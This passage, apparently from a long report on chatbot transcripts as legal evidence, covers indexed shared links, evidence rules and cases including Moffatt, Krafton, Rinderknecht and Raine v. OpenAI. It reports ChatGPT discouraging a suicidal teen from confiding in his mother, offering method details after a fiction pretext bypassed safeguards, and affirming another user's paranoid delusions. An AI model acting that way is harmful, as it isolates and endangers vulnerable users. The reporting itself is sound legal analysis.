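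The true number was much larger. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* described a researcher's collection of nearly 100,000 conversations, including discussions of confidential contracts and users' relationships. OpenAI did not dispute the figure, according to a Slashdot post of the same title. Weeks later, Grok conversations also appeared in Google's search results. Tom's Guide's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chatbot conversations are showing up in Google* cited a Forbes count of more than 300,000 indexed chats.

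In July 2026, shared Claude conversations also appeared in search results. Fortune (2026) reported that members of a Reddit discussion had found a search phrase that brought up a long list of them, some reportedly containing names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. According to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026), Anthropic said that search engines could find a chat only after someone had posted its link where search engines could see it, such as a forum. Critics replied that the label "Anyone with a link" did not make this clear, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic now states on its help page that every shared chat carries a "noindex" instruction, which asks search engines to leave the page out of their results. OpenAI likewise says that its shared pages are not intended for indexing.

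These instructions make accidental exposure less likely, but a user who wants to show that nothing earlier in the chat prompted an answer still has to publish everything that came before it. OpenAI advises people to keep health information and financial details out of shared content, yet a dispute over a chatbot's medical or financial advice is likely to involve them. Users who follow OpenAI's advice may share only one answer or go back to a screenshot, which leaves readers without the context. Some designs for transcripts signed by the provider are meant to let users hide parts of a record that others can still verify.

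Employers often block public links. According to Google (2026), public sharing of Gemini chats is off for organisations until an administrator enables it. Members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans cannot create public links. They can share chats with colleagues and, if an administrator permits it, invite specific outsiders by email. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* explains that invitees see the sharer's name. An invitation therefore suits a private dispute better than an anonymous link, since the recipient learns whose account the chat came from, but the public cannot check the chat.

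### Dead links and archive copies

Some links expire without anyone deciding to remove them. Google deletes Gemini links after six months by default. It also deletes a link if the user or an automatic deletion setting erases any part of the chat. Links from Duck.ai, the search company DuckDuckGo's chatbot service, expire after 30 days, according to the company's *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*. Expiration limits the harm from a leaked link, but many consumer disputes and most lawsuits last longer than 30 days.

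An independent archive can preserve the page. The best known is the Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages. Because the archive fetches the page from the provider's server, the user cannot alter the text before it is stored, as they could with a file saved on their own computer. The copy also stays the same if the user later changes the title, adds messages or deletes the chat.

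Archives have saved many shared chats. In August 2025, a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database found more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* described a broader collection there, from several chatbots. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* reported that The Washington Post had analysed 47,000 archived conversations to learn what people use ChatGPT for. These copies prolonged the privacy problem for users, because removing a chat from Google's results did not remove it from the archive.

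An archive copy may not last either. In the August report, the Internet Archive said it would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude ChatGPT pages, though OpenAI had not yet made one. Hakan later found, in *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine*, that the conversations no longer seemed to be accessible, but did not say who had removed them. Saving a page with more than one archive is safer. *sharetrawl*, a separate research collection of shared chats, opens each address in a real browser and lets people check whether it has captured a particular link. Archives cannot capture ChatGPT workspace links, because only signed-in colleagues can open them.

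The archive's copy leaves out whatever the shared page left out. The provider hasn't signed it, so a sceptic has to trust that the archive recorded the page faithfully. The copy's date shows only that the page existed by the day it was archived. The user may have shared the conversation months after it took place, and the provider may have changed the model in between.

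## Chat records as proof of what was said: Moffatt, Krafton and Rinderknecht

In court, somebody has to vouch for a chat record, and the other side can then object. The record does not need a working link or a digital signature. Often the parties need it only to prove that an exchange took place. For example, an airline passenger who sues over a chatbot's bad advice has to show that the chatbot gave it, and the claim depends on the advice having been wrong.

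### What US courts require before a jury sees a chat

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in US federal courts, and most states have modelled their own rules on them. Under Rule 901(a), a party that offers a document must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the document is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could make that finding. The jury then decides whether the document is genuine. Cole (2026), in *AI-generated evidence in California courts*, quotes a nearly identical test from California's Evidence Code.

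The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. If the customer with the coffee machine offers a screenshot as a picture of one answer, their own testimony will usually be enough. But if they offer it as the whole conversation, the shop can point to what is missing.

That testimony falls under Rule 901(b)(1), which covers a witness with knowledge. The customer swears to typing the question, seeing the answer and taking the screenshot, and the shop's lawyer can cross-examine. Cole finds it hard to say who could give such testimony for an AI-generated document, since neither the person who wrote the prompt nor the people who trained the model may know whether the output is accurate. This is mostly not a problem when accuracy is not at issue, because the user knows what appeared on the screen.

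Rule 901(b)(4) lets a party authenticate a record by its contents and other distinctive characteristics, taken together with the circumstances. If a message in a chat on the customer's phone mentions the order number and the date of purchase, the customer probably typed it. Such details are much weaker evidence that the chatbot wrote its half, because a customer who forged the answers would know them too.

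Rule 902 allows a written certificate in place of a live witness, as long as the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect the record. Three of its paragraphs suit chat records:

- Rule 902(11) covers business records. An employee of the shop, or of OpenAI, could certify that the company made the log at the time of the chat as a regular part of its business.
- Rule 902(13) covers the output of an electronic system. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results, for instance that the logging software correctly records each message and its time.
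- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. An examiner certifies that the copy matches the original, normally by comparing hashes.

A certificate proves only what the person signing it could know. Matching hashes show that the examiner's copy is the same as the file on the phone, but they would also match if the customer had edited the file before the examiner copied it. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), prosecutors offered Facebook chats with a certificate from the company. A federal appeals court held that the certificate alone was not enough to authenticate them, because Facebook could confirm that messages had passed between two accounts but not who had written them. The court found enough other evidence to tie the account to the defendant. A certificate from OpenAI would likewise show what ChatGPT sent to an account, but not who was using the account.

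### Hearsay: the chatbot's words and the user's

A judge may exclude even an authentic record if it is hearsay, a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts distrust such statements because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. Rule 801(b) defines the speaker as a person, so courts generally treat a machine's output as outside the rule. An article on Pace University's advocacy blog gives breathalyser readings and GPS data as uncontroversial examples.

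A chatbot's answer is less like an instrument reading. One example in the article is a chatbot that tells a user the deadline for filing an injury claim. If the user offers that answer to explain why they filed late, it is not hearsay on any view, because they need only prove that they received it. If someone offers it to prove the real deadline, it still has no human speaker, but the court has to consider whether it is reliable, which Rule 901(b)(9) and the proposed Rule 707 address. Cole calls it a paradox that the less a human contributed to an output, the more easily it avoids the hearsay rule. But when a chatbot quotes a person's statement from a web page, that statement still has a human speaker, and the rule can still apply to it.

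A user's prompts are a person's words, so they can be hearsay. Many, such as "What is your returns policy?", assert nothing and so aren't hearsay. Even when a prompt does assert something, Rule 801(d)(2) excludes it from the definition of hearsay if it is a party's own statement and the opposing party offers it. Prosecutors can therefore use a defendant's prompts, and a plaintiff suing a company can use what its executive typed about company business.

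A defendant who wants to introduce one of his own prompts in his defense cannot use that rule and needs a hearsay exception. Rule 803(3) admits statements of a person's intentions or feelings at the time, such as "I'm planning to return this tomorrow". Rules 803(1) and 803(2) admit a person's descriptions of an event made as it happens or while still under the stress of it. The Pace University article points out that these exceptions depend on a human speaker's state of mind and so make little sense for software.

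The business records exception, Rule 803(6), can cover a company's chat log. It does not automatically cover customers' statements in the log, because customers have no duty to the company to report accurately.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a screenshot the airline accepted

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within days, and did not get a refund.

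The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay a total of $812.02. He decided the case on written submissions alone. The tribunal may accept evidence that a court would not. The record of the chat was Moffatt's own screenshot, which Moffatt vouched for in those submissions. Rivers quoted part of the chatbot's answer but gave only Moffatt's description of the question.

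Moffatt's screenshot was the easiest kind of record to forge, but Moffatt had emailed it to Air Canada on 5 February 2023, while still trying to get the refund. Three days later an employee replied that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. After that reply Air Canada could hardly have claimed that the screenshot was fake, and the decision mentions no such claim. In its formal response the airline denied "each and every" allegation in standard wording, but it produced no evidence to the contrary and gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot.

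Air Canada argued instead that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Both sides accepted that the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to the page with that policy. A plain-text copy of the answer might have lost the link, which supported the airline's best argument. Rivers rejected that argument because customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on contract terms. Moffatt had shown Rivers the chatbot's words, but the airline described the terms without supplying them, and Rivers held that it had failed to prove them.

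The screenshot had to prove only that Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt this advice. Moffatt's refund did not depend on how often the chatbot gave others the same advice. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a false or misleading statement, so the answer did not need to be true. A US court would therefore not have treated it as hearsay.

### Krafton: a deleted chat and a copied one

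Krafton, a South Korean video game company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more, called an earnout, if the studio earned enough revenue. The agreement left the studio's three leaders in control and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for cause. In spring 2025, Krafton forecast that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would probably trigger a large payment. It dismissed all three leaders in July.

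The former shareholders' representative sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in corporate disputes. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) ruled in March that the dismissals had breached the agreement. She reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence.

Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had asked ChatGPT about the earnout, and Will drew on two of these exchanges. The first took place around 2 June 2025, after a colleague, Maria Park, had warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the money even if it dismissed the leaders for cause. Kim deleted that chat, and at trial he admitted deleting specific, relevant ChatGPT logs. But he had already described the answer to Park in a Slack message: "Now, chatgpt starts to answer that it is difficult to cancel the earn-out."

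Will used this message and Kim's testimony to establish what ChatGPT had told him, and noted the deletion in a footnote. Her opinion quotes the chatbot's answer as "difficult to cancel". Those words come from Kim's message to Park, though a reader could easily take them for ChatGPT's own.

US evidence law allows this kind of reconstruction. A party that wants to prove what a document contained must normally produce it, but Federal Rule 1007 lets the party use its opponent's testimony or written statement instead. Delaware's rules closely follow the federal ones. Deleting the chat therefore did not hide the answer Kim had already passed on, but it deprived the court of the exact wording, Kim's prompt, and anything else in the conversation.

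The second exchange survived because Kim had shared ChatGPT's answer with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy. Will reproduced a long passage from the answer, a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". It recommended presenting the dispute as a matter of quality and fan trust, locking down the studio's publishing rights, and preparing materials for a legal defence. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, took control of publishing on the online game shop Steam, and sent the founders a legal letter.

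Even this copy is probably not word for word. Its exhibit number ends with the same letter as that of an exhibit the opinion labels a translation, so the English wording may be a translator's.

Kim confirmed the exchanges under oath, although they hurt his own side. Krafton contested the reasons for the dismissals, but the opinion records no dispute about whether the chats took place. The chats helped to prove what Kim wanted and the order of events. For that purpose, it did not matter whether the earnout really was difficult to cancel, so the hearsay rule did not prevent the use of ChatGPT's advice.

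Will's account of the facts does not quote the prompt that produced the strategy. In the lawsuit, a leading prompt would only have been further evidence of Kim's aims.

The title of Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger's *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* overstates the importance of the chats. Will found a breach because Krafton did not have cause, as the contract defined it, for the dismissals, and because its managers had long known about the changes in the founders' roles that it later complained about. Ordinary messages were at least as revealing as the chats. Yoon wrote to Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim answered "Set a date."

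Executives also cannot assume such chats will stay private. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that the chats may not be privileged if they don't involve a lawyer's advice. Alston & Bird (2026) reported that in February a federal court in New York denied privilege for documents a defendant had made with an AI tool.

### United States v. Rinderknecht: prompts as evidence of intent

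The Palisades Fire of January 2025 killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of homes in and around Los Angeles. In October 2025 an agent of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) swore an affidavit to obtain a warrant for Jonathan Rinderknecht's arrest. The agent alleged that Rinderknecht had lit a smaller fire on New Year's Day, and that it smouldered underground for a week before strong winds revived it. A grand jury later indicted him on three counts, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Federal Grand Jury Indicts Former L.A. Resident Charged with Starting Palisades Fire*.

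The affidavit, filed with the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States of America v. Jonathan Rinderknecht* (2025), quotes three of his ChatGPT prompts:

- In July 2024 he asked for a painting of a burning forest, with a crowd of poor people at a gate and the rich behind it "watching the world burn down".
- In November 2024 he wrote that he had burned his Bible and felt liberated. The agent matched this with a message to a relative in August about burning it.
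- On 1 January 2025, minutes after the first fire started, he asked whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. ChatGPT's answer was "Yes", with an explanation that the agent did not reproduce.

The third prompt came from a three-minute recording Rinderknecht made of his iPhone's screen while he repeatedly tried to call 911 and typed the question. The affidavit does not explain how investigators obtained the other two. Axios' *Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city* (2025) quotes a statement, evidently from OpenAI, that the company had "responded to standard law enforcement requests" about him.

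An affidavit for an arrest warrant needs to show only probable cause, and the agent noted that this one described conversations "in substance and in part only". The cigarette question appears in the affidavit twice, once with a question mark and once without. At trial, the rule of completeness lets the defence ask for omitted parts.

Prosecutors used more of the chats at the trial in June 2026. Ding and Weber's *Prosecutors paint Palisades Fire suspect as a premeditated arsonist in opening statements* (2026) reported that a prosecutor showed jurors one of the prompts on the first day. The next day the lead investigator, ATF agent Michael Montevidoni, testified about Rinderknecht's use of ChatGPT, according to *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony* (2026). According to MCAC's summary, *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI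 use* (2026), an agent also told jurors that shortly after investigators served a search warrant, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to delete all his video messages from Apple's iCloud.

Jurors could read some of ChatGPT's replies too. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reported that Rinderknecht had cursed at the chatbot when it flagged the scenes he requested as too violent. In the transcript quoted by News Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect's vision of burning city* (2026), ChatGPT objected to "the depiction of widespread suffering" and he answered, "That's the reality." Without ChatGPT's replies, jurors would not have known what he was angry about.

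The reported objections concerned unfairness rather than forgery. Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, argued that the AI-generated pictures would be "very, very prejudicial". The Associated Press (2026) reported that Judge Anne Hwang barred the pictures at a hearing in May but let prosecutors show the prompts. The distinction makes sense because the prompts show what Rinderknecht asked for, while much of a picture's emotional effect comes from details the model supplied.

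Hwang also excluded testimony that Rinderknecht had burned a Bible, according to the Miami Herald's *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible*. Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude even authentic and relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

The chats could prove that someone typed these words on Rinderknecht's account or phone at particular times, but their meaning was open to argument. The agent believed Rinderknecht had recorded the cigarette question to create evidence of an innocent explanation. A smoker who feared he had started a fire by accident could have asked the same question. Rinderknecht gave investigators conflicting accounts of whether he had smoked on the hill that night. Investigators ruled out a cigarette mainly because of the weather and how quickly the fire grew, and the recording could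 not have settled whether a cigarette was the cause. The request for a painting is even weaker evidence, since people ask for pictures of disasters for many reasons and he made it almost six months before the fire.

The first jury deadlocked. Ten jurors favored acquittal, according to the headline of Associated Press' *Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial* (2026), as republished by a Florida television station. In November a second jury convicted Rinderknecht of arson, according to Scripps News' *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson* (2026). Neither result shows how much the chats mattered, because prosecutors also had camera footage, his phone's location and a lighter from his car.

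### A certified capture in France

In France, someone who wants to preserve a web page as evidence can hire a *commissaire de justice*, a court officer whose duties include recording facts for legal disputes. Under a 2016 ordinance, civil courts accept the officer's findings as true unless someone proves otherwise. Criminal courts treat them only as information.

A French technical standard from 2010, NF Z67-147, sets out a procedure for recording web pages. The officer describes the computer and its internet connection, checks the clock and clears the browser's stored files. The officer also checks that the browser is not using a proxy, an intermediate server that could supply an outdated copy. After these checks, the officer opens the page, saves images of it and attaches them to a signed report. The standard is not compulsory, but a report that omits such checks may carry less weight in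 court.

This procedure would prevent the forgery with browser developer tools, because the officer loads the page on a computer that the customer has not touched. It would work for a shared link, or for a saved conversation if the customer signed in to the account from the officer's computer. But the officer may record only what can be observed, without offering an opinion. A report made weeks after a chat cannot establish which custom instructions were active when the chatbot answered. If the officer types the customer's question again, the report will record a new answer instead of the one the customer received.

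### Which records were hardest to challenge

Xing and colleagues observe that chat records in court depend on seized devices, trust in a platform's logs or later admissions, and have no cryptographic guarantee. In these three cases, admissions were the hardest to challenge, because a company has little chance of persuading a court that an exchange never happened once its own employee or chief executive has confirmed it. Air Canada's email made it safe to rely on a screenshot that could easily have been forged, and Kim's Slack message and testimony proved the gist of a chat he had deleted.

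Rinderknecht's screen recording was also hard to dismiss as a fake, because he had made it before anyone accused him. He could still dispute why he made it. Certified provider logs would be similarly strong evidence of the text, but a party could still dispute who was using the account.

A user's own screenshot is the easiest record to challenge if nobody else has confirmed it. If Air Canada had produced logs showing a different answer, Moffatt would have needed more than his screenshot. A customer who has only a screenshot should send it to the company promptly and ask the company to preserve its log of the chat, which may be the only independent copy.

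## Excerpts against the whole record: Raine v. OpenAI

Accurate quotations can give a false picture of a long conversation. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court, both sides rely on the same teenager's chats with ChatGPT and draw opposite conclusions from them.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT for about seven months, at first mainly for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the chats when they searched his devices, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers, and that these failures led to their son's death.

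### What the parents quoted

In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents quote selected passages from what they describe as thousands of chats. Several passages support their claim that ChatGPT drew their son Adam away from people who could have helped him. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". After he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to and added: "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The parents also allege that it told him about methods and offered to help him write a final letter.

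The parents' lawyers acknowledge in the complaint that ChatGPT also sent helpful messages, including crisis resources, "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and advice to get medical attention. But they mostly summarise these messages, while quoting the harmful ones at length. In one exchange they replaced ChatGPT's reply with the bracketed note "Initially resists, providing crisis resources", which doesn't show how firmly the chatbot refused.

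Some of the cuts are smaller. The complaint's introduction ends one of ChatGPT's answers with a full stop, but a longer quotation many pages later shows that the sentence continues with a condition. The omitted words do not make the answer safe, but anyone who read only the introduction would think the sentence was complete.

The complaint also gives two dates for the offer to help with a letter. The introduction places it five days before Adam's death, and the detailed account places it in the early hours of 10 April, the day before he died. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, later said that such an offer came in the last hours of Adam's life. The timestamps in a full transcript could show which date is right, or whether there was more than one offer.

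### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which OpenAI published the same day, described the quotations as "selective portions of his chats that require more context" but did not call any of them false. OpenAI had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, so the public cannot read them.

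According to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death. The company's lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". They also cited messages in which he described having suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and said that people had ignored his cries for help. NBC News' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reported that the company also argued that Adam's "failure to heed warnings" was partly to blame and that he had tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

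Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else, including Adam. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, he added that OpenAI and Altman had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life".

Neither side has publicly disputed the other's main evidence. OpenAI does not dispute the wording of the harmful answers, and Edelson did not dispute in reply that ChatGPT often recommended help. According to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database, Adam's father saw messages about help lines "again and again" when he read the chats.

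### How the same exchange supports both sides

The exchange with the bracketed note could help either side, depending on where the quotation starts and stops. ChatGPT first responded to a dangerous question with crisis resources. Adam then wrote that he was building a character, and ChatGPT answered the question. OpenAI can present the first reply as a working safeguard and Adam's next message as a deliberate way around it, while his parents can present the second reply as proof that the safeguard was useless.

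In the message before the exchange, ChatGPT had offered to help if Adam was asking "from a writing or world-building angle". His parents argue that this taught him the excuse he then used. Including that message makes it harder to describe his explanation as a trick he invented himself.

A single sentence can support both accounts. In March, ChatGPT offered to help Adam work out who "might be safest" to confide in, if he ever decided to tell anyone. OpenAI could reasonably count this as pointing him to a trusted person. The parents quote it as an example of ChatGPT making itself the gatekeeper to other people, because it went on to offer to "keep it just here, just us". Here, the longer quotation favours the parents.

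The full chats would not settle every disagreement about context. Adam's messages show that he told ChatGPT people had ignored him, but they don't establish whether people had done so. OpenAI has also looked for evidence outside the chats. Bellan (2025) reported in *OpenAI requested memorial attendee list in ChatGPT suicide lawsuit* that the company had asked the family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with any photographs, videos and eulogies.

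### What the counts can prove

Both sides also use totals. The parents' lawyers counted 213 times that Adam mentioned suicide and 1,275 times that ChatGPT did. The father repeated the second figure in his September testimony to a US Senate committee (Raine, 2025). The Washington Post made its own count from account data that the family's lawyers supplied. The Post found 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of one method, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*.

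The Post's 74 and OpenAI's "more than 100" may both be right, because a reply that suggests talking to a relative directs the user to a trusted person, but a journalist might not count it as a warning. Messages recommending a suicide prevention line contain the word "suicide", so unless the lawyers excluded them, the figure of 1,275 that the parents cite against OpenAI includes some of ChatGPT's attempts to help.

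OpenAI's count would be a good answer to a claim that ChatGPT never told Adam to seek help. It is also relevant to the company's argument that he ignored warnings, and to how the chatbot usually responded. But the parents' main claim is about particular answers, including the one about keeping things from his mother. A hundred good replies on other occasions do not make that answer harmless, just as a pharmacist who fills a hundred prescriptions correctly is still responsible for a wrong one.

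The total also doesn't show when the helpful messages appeared. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations. If most of the 100 messages came early in Adam's chats, or in short ones, the total would be little evidence of how ChatGPT responded in the long conversations near the end. The bracketed exchange could also add one to OpenAI's total, even though ChatGPT gave the dangerous information soon afterwards. A more useful count would include the date of each helpful message and what the chatbot wrote next.

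The parents' lawyers write that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for signs of danger, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. This trend is better evidence of a worsening crisis than the total of 1,275, but automated scores can be badly wrong. According to the complaint, the software gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, one of the most alarming items in the record.

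### The rule of completeness

Courts have long had a remedy for misleading excerpts, called the rule of completeness. In federal courts it is Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which was last amended in December 2023. Suppose that the customer with the coffee machine had written to the shop's chatbot, "I bought it 45 days ago, but you only delivered it last week." At a trial in federal court, the shop shows the jury only the words "I bought it 45 days ago". The rule then works as follows:

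1. The shop introduces part of a statement as evidence. Until a party does this, the rule does not apply, so it does not cover quotations in a complaint or a press statement.
2. The customer asks the judge to have the rest introduced. An opponent can ask for any other part of the same statement, or for a separate one, such as a later message.
3. The customer can insist that the jury see the missing words straight away, instead of days later when it is the customer's turn to present evidence. The customer may also choose to wait.
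4. The judge decides whether the missing words "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Courts usually ask whether the words explain the excerpt or keep it from misleading the jury. The delivery date does both. A complaint about the coffee elsewhere in the chat would do neither, even if it made the jury more sympathetic.
5. If the words pass this test, the shop cannot keep them out as hearsay. That objection would otherwise be a strong one, because the customer is offering their own earlier statement to prove when the machine arrived.

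The last step is the most important change made in 2023. Before then, some courts excluded the missing words as hearsay, so a party could present a misleading excerpt and block the correction. The amendment also extended the rule to unrecorded spoken statements, which matters less for chatbots because their conversations are normally saved as text.

*Raine* is in state court, where section 356 of California's Evidence Code applies instead. When one party introduces part of a conversation, the other may introduce "the whole on the same subject". If a party introduces a detached statement, the opponent may add any other statement needed to understand it. California courts interpret "the same subject" broadly and allow the additional material despite a hearsay objection. Section 356 does not require the jury to hear the rest immediately, so the judge has more control over the timing.

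If the parents read the jury the answer about "this space", OpenAI could ask for the words that their lawyers replaced with an ellipsis in the complaint, and for the messages around the answer. It would find it harder to use section 356 to add a helpful message from another chat three months earlier. The company could argue that all the chats about Adam's mental health were one conversation on one subject. ChatGPT's memory feature partly supports that argument because, according to the complaint, it carried personal details from one chat to another. His parents could reply that the earlier message doesn't help explain the later one.

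OpenAI can offer the chatbot's helpful messages as evidence in its own defence without relying on the rule, provided it meets the usual requirements, including authentication. The rule would also help the parents. If OpenAI showed the jury a reply recommending a help line, the parents could ask for the answer that followed.

### Who can read the record

The parties can use these rules only if they have the missing text. Adam's parents had his devices, and their lawyers had enough of his account data to share with a newspaper. OpenAI has the copies on its servers and can look up information users never see, such as the system prompt and the model version. To get these records, the parents have to request them from OpenAI and, if it refuses, ask the judge to order their release.

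A family without access to the dead person's devices is in a much weaker position. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, generally bars companies that carry or store electronic communications from disclosing their contents without consent. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the administrators of a dead person's estate can give that consent for email. The ruling allowed Yahoo to release the messages but did not order it to.

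Most US states have also passed versions of a model law on access to a dead person's online accounts. It gives priority to any choice the person made in a tool the company provides, then to their will, and then to the company's terms of service. According to the blog veda.ng, ChatGPT chats come under the same federal restrictions as email, and OpenAI offers no tool for naming someone to receive them. The blog is a weak source for a legal question that courts have barely considered, but if it is right, the chats of someone who died without a will covering them would be hard to obtain without OpenAI's cooperation or a court order.

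The judge and both legal teams can read the sealed transcripts in *Raine*, but the public cannot check whether OpenAI's "more than 100" helpful messages were urgent and specific or a stock phrase at the end of a harmful answer, or how many of the 1,275 mentions of suicide were attempts to help. TechCrunch noted that it could not view the transcripts. The Washington Post could examine the account data only because one side's lawyers had supplied it.

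Such records contain a boy's most painful thoughts and may mention relatives and friends who have no part in the lawsuit, which are good reasons to keep them private. But in a 17 December update to its statement, OpenAI wrote that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision. In California, a judge can seal a court record only if a specific interest outweighs the public's right to see it, and must seal no more than necessary. The family's wishes weaken the case for sealing everything, although the privacy of other people in the chats could still justify removing some passages.

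### The Adams case: a lawsuit over missing chats

In a similar lawsuit, the plaintiff says OpenAI will not provide the full record. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco in December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT strengthened Soelberg's delusions and directed them at his mother. Edelson is also the estate's lead lawyer.

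Soelberg had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his chats. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the videos show ChatGPT telling him he was not mentally ill and agreeing that people were conspiring against him. The public chats do not specifically discuss Soelberg killing himself or his mother. The estate says that OpenAI has declined to provide the full chat history.

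The videos are good evidence of what they show, but Soelberg chose what to post. He may have left out answers that questioned his beliefs, or answers worse than any made public. The estate claims that the chatbot never suggested that he speak to a mental health professional. A single message could disprove this, but confirming it would require the complete chats. Edelson told Courthouse News (*Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, 2025) that the logs "promise to document that pattern in detail", but this is a prediction, since his client says it does not have them.

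OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to refuse. Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate was asking for another person's private conversations. But the refusal leaves OpenAI the only party that can read the missing chats. A judge can settle such a dispute by ordering a provider to hand over logs, as a federal judge did in a newspaper lawsuit described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

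The Adams estate soon had to wait to ask for such an order. On 3 February 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including *Raine* and the Adams case, over the objections of the plaintiffs in both. He paused all 12 until a judge was assigned to manage them together, and barred new motions over access to evidence in the meantime. The parties still had to discuss existing evidence disputes in good faith. By August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge and had approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs.

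Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI argued that the case was too similar to the one in state court, but on 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that he saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue. The administrator of Soelberg's estate represents the user, so she has a stronger claim to his chats than his mother's executor does. If both cases reach trial, lawyers may present the same conversations under different completeness rules, Rule 106 in federal court and section 356 in state court.

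## Chatbot answers offered as expert evidence: Matter of Weber and proposed Rule 707

The two sides in *Raine* disagree about what ChatGPT told Adam and how it affected him, and neither needs the chatbot's answers to be true. Sometimes, though, a party wants the court to believe a chatbot's answer, such as a calculation of how much money someone lost. The court then has to decide whether the answer is reliable, even if the transcript is complete and authentic.

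### The expert who forgot his prompt

*Matter of Weber* (2024), also known as *In re Weber*, is a decision by the Saratoga County Surrogate's Court in New York about a family trust. Michael Weber died in 2003, and his sister Susan became trustee for his son Owen. In January 2022, she sold the trust's holiday property on Cat Island in the Bahamas for $485,000. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and had kept it partly for her own holidays.

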